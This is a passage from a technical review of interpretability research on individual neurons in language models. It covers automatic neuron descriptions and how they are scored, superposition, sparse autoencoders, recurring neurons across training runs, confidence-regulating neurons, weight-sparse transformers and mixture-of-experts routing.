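Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each source also occupies its own region of BERT's representation space, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction differ between sources. Finally, people vary in how readily they see patterns, and one annotator found nearly three times as many per set as another.

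These coordinates have no privileged basis, so it is unsurprising that random directions looked just as meaningful. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how MLP neurons compare with random directions. The warning about datasets still applies to MLP neurons, because any unit's top examples depend on the texts searched.

The coordinates did carry some meaning. For about 1.6% of pairings of a coordinate with a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four sources as the coordinate's value rose. This would almost never happen by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues found these trends by looking at the whole range of values, and they argue that the trends are hard to spot in the top ten sentences.

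### Descriptions written and scored by a model

Reading examples by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises the method, which has three steps:

1. Find the five excerpts, each 64 tokens long, that activate the neuron most. Show GPT-4 the tokens with their activations and ask for a short explanation.
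2. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and some other excerpts, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token. This is called simulation.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A perfect explanation scores 1 and a useless one about 0. Only the pattern matters, so predicting 0, 0, 8, 0 when the real activations are 0, 0, 2, 0 still scores 1.

Few neurons scored well, and the average score was only 0.15. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and that most of these were "not very interesting". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6%. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* reports that 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7.

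A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern, that the neuron has no short description, or that the description is right but GPT-4 simulated the neuron badly from it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) points out that the simulator is itself an opaque model, so a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the description.

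### False positives, false negatives and causal effect

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active. To look for false negatives, they searched a large text collection for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the passages fit the explanation.

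On average, 36% of the phrases that fit an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the text that activated it did not fit the explanation. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons.

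This test is strict because it counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero. But choosing the best threshold for each neuron raised the average F1 only to 0.60.

An explanation can score highly despite these errors because Bills and colleagues used top examples for half of the test excerpts and random ones for the other half. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". None of the top examples will show the mistake. If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

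Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed that the sampling causes the problem. They added false positive labels to correct descriptions and checked whether the correlation score fell. It fell in over 99% of cases when they sampled inputs evenly, but in only 60% when half the inputs were ones that activated the neuron most strongly.

For the causal test, Huang and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons carry the year, the model should answer "2001". Other tasks involved converting units, comparing numbers, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals.

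Neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random neurons on every task except those about numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts had a much larger effect, but this comparison favours them because the researchers selected them on those same prompts. The failure to beat random neurons is more informative, although a label as broad as "numbers" may cover neurons that do quite different things. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

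Some of the explanations are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". In "mentions of pizza and related food items", for example, the related items could be toppings, Italian food or both.

### Better scores since 2023

The research organisation Transluce later described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write descriptions and another to simulate activations. They generated 25 descriptions for each neuron and kept the one with the highest score. Five sample descriptions of one neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the best listed word fragments such as "ab" and "stab".

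Because this model has gated neurons, researchers described each neuron's strongest positive and negative activations separately. One neuron's activation was most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and most negative on mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by a human expert, one of the researchers. With a simulator that had no special training, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34 respectively. The human wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, so the automatic method had more chances to find a good one. But the automatic method costs about five cents per neuron, while the human needed almost four minutes.

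These scores are much higher than the 2023 average of 0.15, but the model, the texts and the simulator all changed. Choi and colleagues also chose descriptions using 20 top examples and only 5 random ones, a mix even less likely to expose a description that is too broad. They report "bible" neurons that also activate on text unrelated to the Bible, and note that the behaviour they want to explain sometimes depends on weaker activations, which their descriptions may not cover.

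More recent results raise doubts about how repeatable such scores are. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 SAE features per experiment in each of two models and measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. The share was 0.86 in one model and 0.93 in the other when they reworded the descriptions, but about zero in both when they drew a new random sample of activating texts. The ten best-explained features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

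van der Ben and colleagues didn't test neurons, and their excerpts were only 32 tokens long, so the problem may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a score from a single sample is weak evidence that one particular unit has a good description. They recommend repeating the scoring with new samples before relying on it.

Another weakness is that most descriptions cover only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. *ADAG* (2026) therefore adds a second description, of the words that the neuron makes more or less likely. A simulator then uses only that description to predict the neuron's effect on possible continuations, on a scale from −10 to 10.

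### Different meanings at different activations

A single label will also fail if a neuron is polysemantic, as superposition leads one to expect. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* proposes that a unit's different meanings often occupy different parts of its activation range. Its method, NeuronLens, takes labelled texts for a concept and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each unit's activations on them. The unit's range for that concept is

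μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

which covers about 99% of the concept's activations if they are normally distributed. To suppress the concept, NeuronLens sets the unit to zero only when its activation is in that range.

Suppose a unit's activation averages 3 on science news, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and averages 0.5 on sports news. Its science range is 2 to 4, so an activation of 3.1 becomes 0, while an activation of 0.5 stays unchanged. If the unit averaged 2.5 on sports news instead, most of its activations on sports news would also become 0.

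The study compared this with zeroing the same units completely. The units are coordinates of a late layer's output, not MLP neurons. The researchers changed half of them in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows how much the models' text classification accuracy fell, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Target category, whole unit | Target category, range only | Other categories, whole unit | Other categories, range only |
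|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, article types | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, article types | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges harmed the target category about as much as using whole units, and harmed the other categories less. It also did less damage to Llama's general language ability, raising perplexity on Wikipedia from 7.0 to about 8, compared with about 12 for whole units. But Llama still lost 48 to 66 points on the other categories, so the ranges must overlap heavily. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other categories.

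The selectivity is also partly built in. When a text belongs to the target category, nearly all the chosen units fall within their ranges, so the method sets them to zero. Losing that much of a layer could ruin the answer even if the units had no special role in the category. Applying the same rule to the same number of randomly chosen units would show whether the choice of units matters. NeuronLens also needs labelled categories in advance, so it can't discover a meaning that nobody thought to look for.

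### Several descriptions for one neuron

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a list of concepts. It starts with broad explanations that GPT-4o writes from a neuron's top examples. GPT-4o then splits these into single conditions, such as "active on the # symbol in code comments". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and the system keeps the most typical one from each group. GPT-4o rewrites each remaining condition for up to five rounds, trying eight versions in each and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

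They applied this to 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B averaged about five descriptions each, while those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B averaged between two and three. Rewriting raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama and from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma.

The baseline was the same system without the rewriting step, so these gains show that rewriting helps, but not that several descriptions are better than one. Liu and colleagues compare NeuronScope with Transluce's single descriptions only through examples. They also chose the most frequently active neurons, which may have more meanings than most.

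The number of descriptions is an unreliable count of a neuron's meanings, because the method groups pieces of explanation rather than activations. For one Llama neuron, it produced three descriptions: the word "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. The third includes the other two, so if it is right, the neuron has one meaning. But the third description is far too broad if the neuron responds only to American college towns, as Transluce's description suggests. Testing the neuron on the names of ordinary towns in other countries would help decide between the third description and Transluce's.

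### What a sound test includes

A sound test of a neuron's label, such as "days of the week", would sample texts from the neuron's whole activation range, including those that barely activate it. This can reveal other meanings. For example, one neuron that seemed to detect paper titles also activated on section headings.

The test would also need all seven days and some near misses, such as months, "weekend", "daily" and a character called Friday. Singh and Krishna used near misses when they compared speckle with similar patterns. The texts should come from several sources not used to write the label, such as news, novels, chat and code, and researchers should repeat the test with new samples. Average precision is a suitable score, and so is correlation if the sample isn't weighted towards top examples.

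Passing all these tests supports only the detection claim. To check the causal claim, researchers could adapt Huang and colleagues' test, which used years. They would run the model on "The day after Monday is" but set the neuron's activation to the value it had on "The day after Thursday is". If the causal claim is right, the answer should shift from "Tuesday" towards "Friday", and shift more than it does when they change other neurons by a similar amount.

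## Whether neurons are the right unit of analysis

A good description of a neuron helps to explain a network only if the network's features correspond to individual neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. If a network represents more features than it has neurons (superposition), many features can't have a neuron of their own.

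### Two features in one dimension

*Toy Models of Superposition* studies small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then try to recover the list. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list of features, each column of W is the direction for one feature, h is the compressed version and x′ is the reconstruction.

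In the smallest case, the network has one dimension for two features, A and B. It can store only A, or it can store both as h = A − B, then recover A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). If A is 0.8 and B is 0, then h is 0.8 and both reconstructions are exact. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.6, then h is 0.2, so the network reconstructs A as 0.2 and B as 0, a kind of error called interference.

The features interfere only when both are active, and each reconstruction is then wrong by the smaller of the two values. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error from sharing the dimension is p²/3. Always guessing B's average instead gives an error of p/3 − p²/4.

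| How often each feature is active | Error if the network ignores B | Error if A and B share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% of inputs | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.016 | 0.0008 |
| 1% of inputs | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is four times worse when both features are always active, but about 100 times better when each is active on 1% of inputs. Most features of text are rare. For example, few sentences mention volcanoes, and even fewer mention both volcanoes and tax law.

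### Five features in two dimensions

When the trained networks had five features to store in two dimensions, the arrangement depended on how often the features were active. When every feature was always active, the networks stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

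Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the network's readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones.

But if features 1 and 3 are both active, the reading is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them. The bias and the ReLU then remove features 1 and 3 and leave feature 2, which is not active. Two or more features are active together on 8% of inputs if each is active on 10% of inputs, but on only 0.1% if each is active on 1%.

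Large networks have far more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the researchers say it is very unclear which of their findings apply to real networks.

### Selective neurons and spread-out directions

The compressed dimensions in these examples have no privileged basis, so they aren't neurons. When the researchers added a ReLU to the compressed layer, some features aligned with neurons. In a network with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were active on at least half of the inputs. When each feature was active on at most 4% of inputs, it corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, one for each feature, so each neuron helped represent four features.

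A neuron like this can still look like an expert unit. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs. The neuron is active whenever feature 1 is, and on only 3% of other inputs, so its AUROC for feature 1 is above 0.98. But feature 1 is present in only about a quarter of the inputs that activate the neuron. Setting the neuron to zero would also damage three unrelated features and leave the other neuron of the pair working.

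The same can happen when a direction is spread over many neurons. Suppose the direction for "bird" has length 1 and is spread equally over 100 neurons, so a mention of birds raises each neuron's activation by 0.1. If other features make each activation vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, a neuron's average activation differs by two standard deviations between sentences that mention birds and sentences that don't, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. Each neuron alone is a good detector, but it holds only 1% of the direction's squared length. If the variation is independent between neurons, adding up all 100 activations separates the two groups of sentences by 20 standard deviations.

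Researchers would therefore observe high selectivity whether the neuron represented birds by itself or together with 99 other neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If features are directions spread over many neurons, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. The usual tool is the SAE. In a common form, it calculates

f = ReLU(W₁(x − c) + d)

x̂ = W₂f + c

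where x is the list of activations, f is the list of SAE features, x̂ is the reconstruction, and c and d are learned constants. Each column of W₂ is the direction for one feature, and there are usually many times more columns than activations. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, like the one used for sparse probes, but on the features' values instead of on weights.

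Suppose a feature activates two neurons together, each with an activation of 1. An SAE could rebuild this from two directions, one per neuron, with a value of 1 on each and a total penalty of 2λ. It could also use a single direction of length 1 with equal parts in both neurons, with a value of about 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the single direction, which is why an SAE can recover a feature spread across neurons.

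The method has several costs, which Arora and colleagues cite as reasons to prefer neurons:

- **Reconstruction error.** An SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly. Researchers can add the missing part back so that the model works as before, but then some of the computation passes through an error term that nobody can interpret.
- **Feature splitting.** A larger dictionary may divide one feature into several narrower ones, such as birds in recipes and birds in poems. The number of features then depends partly on the size that the researchers chose for the dictionary.
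- **Absorption.** Suppose a dictionary has one feature for birds and another for robins. Since every robin is a bird, the SAE can lower its penalty by letting the robin feature represent both facts and leaving the bird feature inactive. The bird feature then has an exception that its label doesn't mention.

SAEs also have to be trained separately, so a researcher who wants to study how a model changes during training has to train new SAEs or adapt old ones, whereas the neurons are there from the start.

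### Words with several senses

Some of the overlap that researchers attribute to superposition may have a simpler cause. A neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides seems to combine two unrelated concepts, but it may just detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared MLP activations for four kinds of sentence pair, depending on whether the two sentences shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. They summarised the result as

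R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither)

where each term is the average similarity for that kind of pair. R is positive if sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does.

R was positive in every model. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only a meaning, which gave an R of 0.45. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as one would expect if the model works out a word's sense gradually.

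The effect on measures of superposition is harder to judge. For neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word, but all of these inputs contained words with several senses. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for GPT-2, they reclassified only about 10% of the flagged neurons, averaged over the layers, which they call a conservative lower bound. Most of the flagged neurons still count as polysemantic after the correction, and the researchers accept that real superposition exists.

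Ait Hou and Hwa found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features also often fail to separate a word's senses. Between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active for a word responded about equally to both of its senses, and an SAE with four times as many features gave similar results. But this test also counts features that have nothing to do with that word in particular. One example responded to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes word form, but a feature that responds to so many different words can't be detecting any one of them.

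There is evidence that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough room for all its features. Finding a polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show that a lack of space caused it.

### Circuits made of neurons

Even if single neurons are imperfect detectors, a small set of them might explain a behaviour as well as a small set of SAE features does. Arora and colleagues tested this on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must choose, for example, "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the candidate elements on 300 sentence pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs.

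Previous studies had usually compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection. The 100-fold reduction from using neuron activations instead closed much of the gap with SAEs, so some of the apparent advantage of SAEs had come from comparing them with the wrong coordinates.

Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features when the researchers ranked both with integrated gradients. They closed the remaining gap by changing the attribution method to RelP, which works as follows:

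1. Run the model on the sentence as usual.
2. Treat certain numbers from that run as constants: the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers, and the part of the Swish function that makes it nonlinear.
3. Calculate the gradient of the preference for the right verb through this simplified model.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference in its activation, as in attribution patching.

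A gated MLP needs one more correction because each activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, which counts the product twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this multiplication. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the version of integrated gradients in the study.

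With RelP, about 200 neurons were almost enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them almost removed it. The study counts a neuron separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. It used the simplified model only to rank the neurons and tested the circuits on the original model. SAE circuits of similar size did about as well, and the pattern was similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

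This is strong evidence that small circuits can be found without SAEs, at least for verb agreement. But a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand, and the comparison measured the circuits' size and effect, not how well people could describe their parts. The circuits also came from averaging over sentences with the same pattern, while Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur across individual examples of a task.

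A second experiment tested whether the neurons had recognisable roles. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers traced 257 neurons and picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a chosen number. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state.

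They also scaled a single "say a capital" neuron in 50 such questions, and in most of them this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence for the causal claim about that neuron. The evidence about the groups is weaker, because the researchers selected each group's members by hand and chose the multiplier separately for each group.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them. This narrows their disagreement with supporters of directions, who could say that if a group of neurons working together is the easiest thing to describe, the group approximates a direction.

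### Neurons that recur across training runs

If neurons are natural units, networks trained separately on the same text should develop many of the same ones. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They recorded the neurons' activations on 100 million tokens and found each neuron's closest match in every other copy.

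With so many candidates, some matches will be close by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other copies, much like the rotation of AlexNet's channels. They scored each neuron by

excess correlation = best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures

averaged over the other four copies. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium scored above 0.5, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

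Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 0.5 for a match is arbitrary, and a neuron can be selective in one network without having a match in another. But the networks compared had the same design and training data, which made matches easier to find. The researchers take the small number of matches as evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of a network's behaviour.

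The neurons that did recur were usually easy to interpret. Many responded to one word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had neurons of their own. Others responded to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical feature or a topic, such as places in Canada. These neurons were typically inactive on most text and strongly active on the rest, as expected of monosemantic neurons.

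Some patterns recurred more reliably than individual neurons. In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that promote a related set of words became common after the middle of the network. Near the end, neurons that suppress such sets were more common. These suppressing neurons are often active when a word from their set is likely but not certain, so they may keep the model from becoming overconfident.

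*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Neurons with close matches in other models appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them still had matches at later stages. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, so they affect the model's predictions, but this doesn't show that they account for most of what the model does.

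### Neurons that regulate confidence

One kind of recurring neuron was puzzling because it had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on which word the model predicted, even though it was in the last layer. Training penalises large weights, so it would normally shrink any that did nothing useful. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that these "entropy neurons" control how confident the model is, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

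After the last layer, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into a score for each possible next token. An entropy neuron adds a vector in a direction that the matrix maps almost to zero. This makes the residual stream larger without favouring any token, so the normalisation step divides by a larger number and all the scores shrink.

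Suppose the scores for "Paris" and "London" are 4 and 2, and no other token matters. The probabilities are then 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron doubles the divisor, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. "Paris" is still the more likely token, but by a smaller margin.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by ablating neurons in GPT-2 Small with and without holding the divisor fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference to the effect of ablating 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and nearly all of it for some. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

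They also studied one of these neurons on repeated text. GPT-2 becomes very confident the second time it reads a passage, because it can copy what came next the first time. When they capped the neuron at its average activation from the first reading, the model's uncertainty (the entropy of its predictions) fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but reduced the loss when the model was confidently wrong.

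The same study describes "token frequency neurons", which shift the model's predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency. One of them made Pythia 410M less confident by suppressing common tokens. The model tended to predict these tokens too often, so suppressing them brought its predictions closer to the actual frequencies.

Entropy neurons are among the best reasons to study individual neurons, because researchers can explain their effect from the weights and confirm it by intervening. A search for neurons that detect a concept could easily have missed them, since their role is to affect the output. But Stolfo and colleagues do not claim that neurons are the right unit of analysis in general. They note that neurons are often polysemantic and that the effects varied between models.

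### When training produces specialised neurons

The toy models show when features share neurons, and more recent work examines when neurons specialise instead. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs with one hidden layer on artificial data that fell into clusters. Each cluster had its own rule for computing the output from the input, and the networks received no cluster labels.

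To do well, the network must recognise the cluster and then apply the right rule. The researchers called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed mostly along the directions that matter for one cluster. They then checked whether more than half of its squared activation came from inputs in that cluster. The table shows the approximate share of active neurons that met both conditions, calculated from the study's averages. ReGLU is a gated design like SwiGLU, but with a ReLU in the gate.

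| Type of neuron | 25 clusters, directions at right angles | 50 clusters, overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10% | 22% |
| GELU | 36% | 49% |
| ReGLU | 42% | 75% |
| SwiGLU | 41% | 27% |

Neurons with random weight directions almost never met the first condition, so training produced the specialisation. Gating had a less consistent effect. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may help language models represent more features while keeping their activations sparse, but SwiGLU, the usual choice in those models, did worse than GELU on the second dataset.

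Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that specialisation can make learning more efficient. In a simplified setting, the number of examples an MLP needs grows only polynomially with the number of clusters, while the methods they compared it with, which use one representation for all clusters, need a number that grows faster than any polynomial.

These results are consistent with superposition, because the networks had 4,096 neurons for at most 50 clusters and each input belonged to only one cluster. The study shows that ordinary training can produce monosemantic neurons when neurons far outnumber clusters, and it claims this only for simple MLPs.

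Researchers can also push a language model towards specialised neurons by limiting its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few residual-stream coordinates, which made it harder to spread a concept over many of them.

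The researchers tested 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed all other activations at their averages. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

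The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first MLP is active on both single and double opening marks. Another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

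The 16-fold difference doesn't measure how much more specialised the neurons are, because the circuits also include residual-stream coordinates, and there is little reason for an ordinary model's features to align with those. Gao and colleagues report that some but not all parts of the circuits had a single meaning across the whole training set.

A better sign of understanding is that researchers used one circuit to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this signal, and the model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

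Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues say such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Among models with the same number of non-zero weights, wider ones were more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also report early results from training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one, which might let researchers use sparse models to study existing ones.

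*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights rather than neurons. It finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, but that this isn't true of ordinary models. In an ordinary model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so even the smallest possible unit can have several meanings.

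## Experts built into mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different way from weight-sparse transformers. They have several MLPs in a layer instead of one, and run only a few of them for each token. According to *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026), the ten top-ranked language models with published designs were all mixture-of-experts models.

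Engineers call each of these MLPs an expert, a term that is easy to confuse with "expert unit". An expert unit is a single neuron that researchers pick out after training, and Fedzechkina et al. call these neurons "experts" too. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model is a sub-network of hundreds or thousands of neurons, whose boundaries engineers fix before training. Engineers don't decide what the sub-network will do, so whether it specialises is an open question, as it is for a neuron.

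| Model | Mixture-of-experts experts per layer | Used for each token | Neurons in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 14,336 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 2,880 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 768 |

### Routing and load balancing

A small component called the router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix, which gives one score per mixture-of-experts expert. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights. The model then runs the k sub-networks with the highest weights and adds up their outputs:

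y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of sub-network i and gᵢ(x) is its weight. Some models rescale the k weights so they add up to 1. Suppose a layer has four sub-networks with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The rescaled weights of the first two are 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x), and the model doesn't compute the other two. The model can therefore have many more parameters without using more computation per token.

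*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) explains that, without intervention, the router tends to send almost everything to a few sub-networks, leaving the rest undertrained. Developers prevent this with load balancing, and many do so by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. The models in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) instead use a newer method that adjusts a bias on each sub-network's score.

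Load balancing discourages experts from specialising by topic. If OLMoE divides its work evenly, each expert sub-network processes one token in eight. A topic that makes up a thousandth of the text can't supply that many tokens, so an expert that handles it must process other text too. Lasy and colleagues add that a training batch may cover only a few topics, in which case balancing the load within the batch forces the router to spread each topic across many experts. That argument is weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens can hold thousands of documents.

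### Early evidence on routing

In 2024, Mixtral's developers checked whether its router assigned tokens to experts by topic and saw no obvious pattern. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to sort tokens by part of speech when they route each token separately, and are more likely to sort by topic when they make one routing choice for a whole input.

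Most of these studies counted how often the router chose each sub-network on text from a labelled source, such as GitHub for code. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAE Interprets MoE* that this method treats every word of a maths problem as mathematics, including the story around it. The method also ignores the weights the router gives the chosen sub-networks, so one that contributes almost nothing counts as much as one that dominates the output.

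### Neurons in mixture-of-experts and dense models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, first studied the neurons inside the sub-networks. They trained k-sparse probes, which use at most k neurons, to detect 58 concepts in six mixture-of-experts models and six dense models, which have a single MLP per layer. The concepts included parts of speech and features of computer code and LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. For each concept, they used 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples, and reported the F1 score of the best layer. In the mixture-of-experts models, they probed each sub-network separately, using only the tokens that the router sent to it, and reported the score of the best one.

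The mixture-of-experts models scored higher in all four categories of concept, and the gap was widest with a single neuron. OLMoE scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token. Mixture-of-experts models that use a smaller fraction of their sub-networks at once also scored higher. Qwen3, which uses 6%, outscored Mixtral, which uses 25%. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

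The design of the test could produce part of this result. It picks the best of 6,144 sub-networks in Qwen3, but the best of only 36 layers in a dense model of similar active size. An average sub-network in Qwen3 also receives only about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, with about 80 of those left for testing, so some will score well by luck. Luck matters less in Mixtral, which has 256 sub-networks that receive about 1,250 tokens each. This difference alone would create a trend in the same direction.

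Part of a neuron's score also comes from the router. If 90% of the tokens it sends to a sub-network are positive examples, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.95. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter. A stricter comparison would score each neuron on all 5,000 tokens, counting its activation as zero when its sub-network doesn't run, and confirm the best neurons on new text.

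### Describing whole sub-networks

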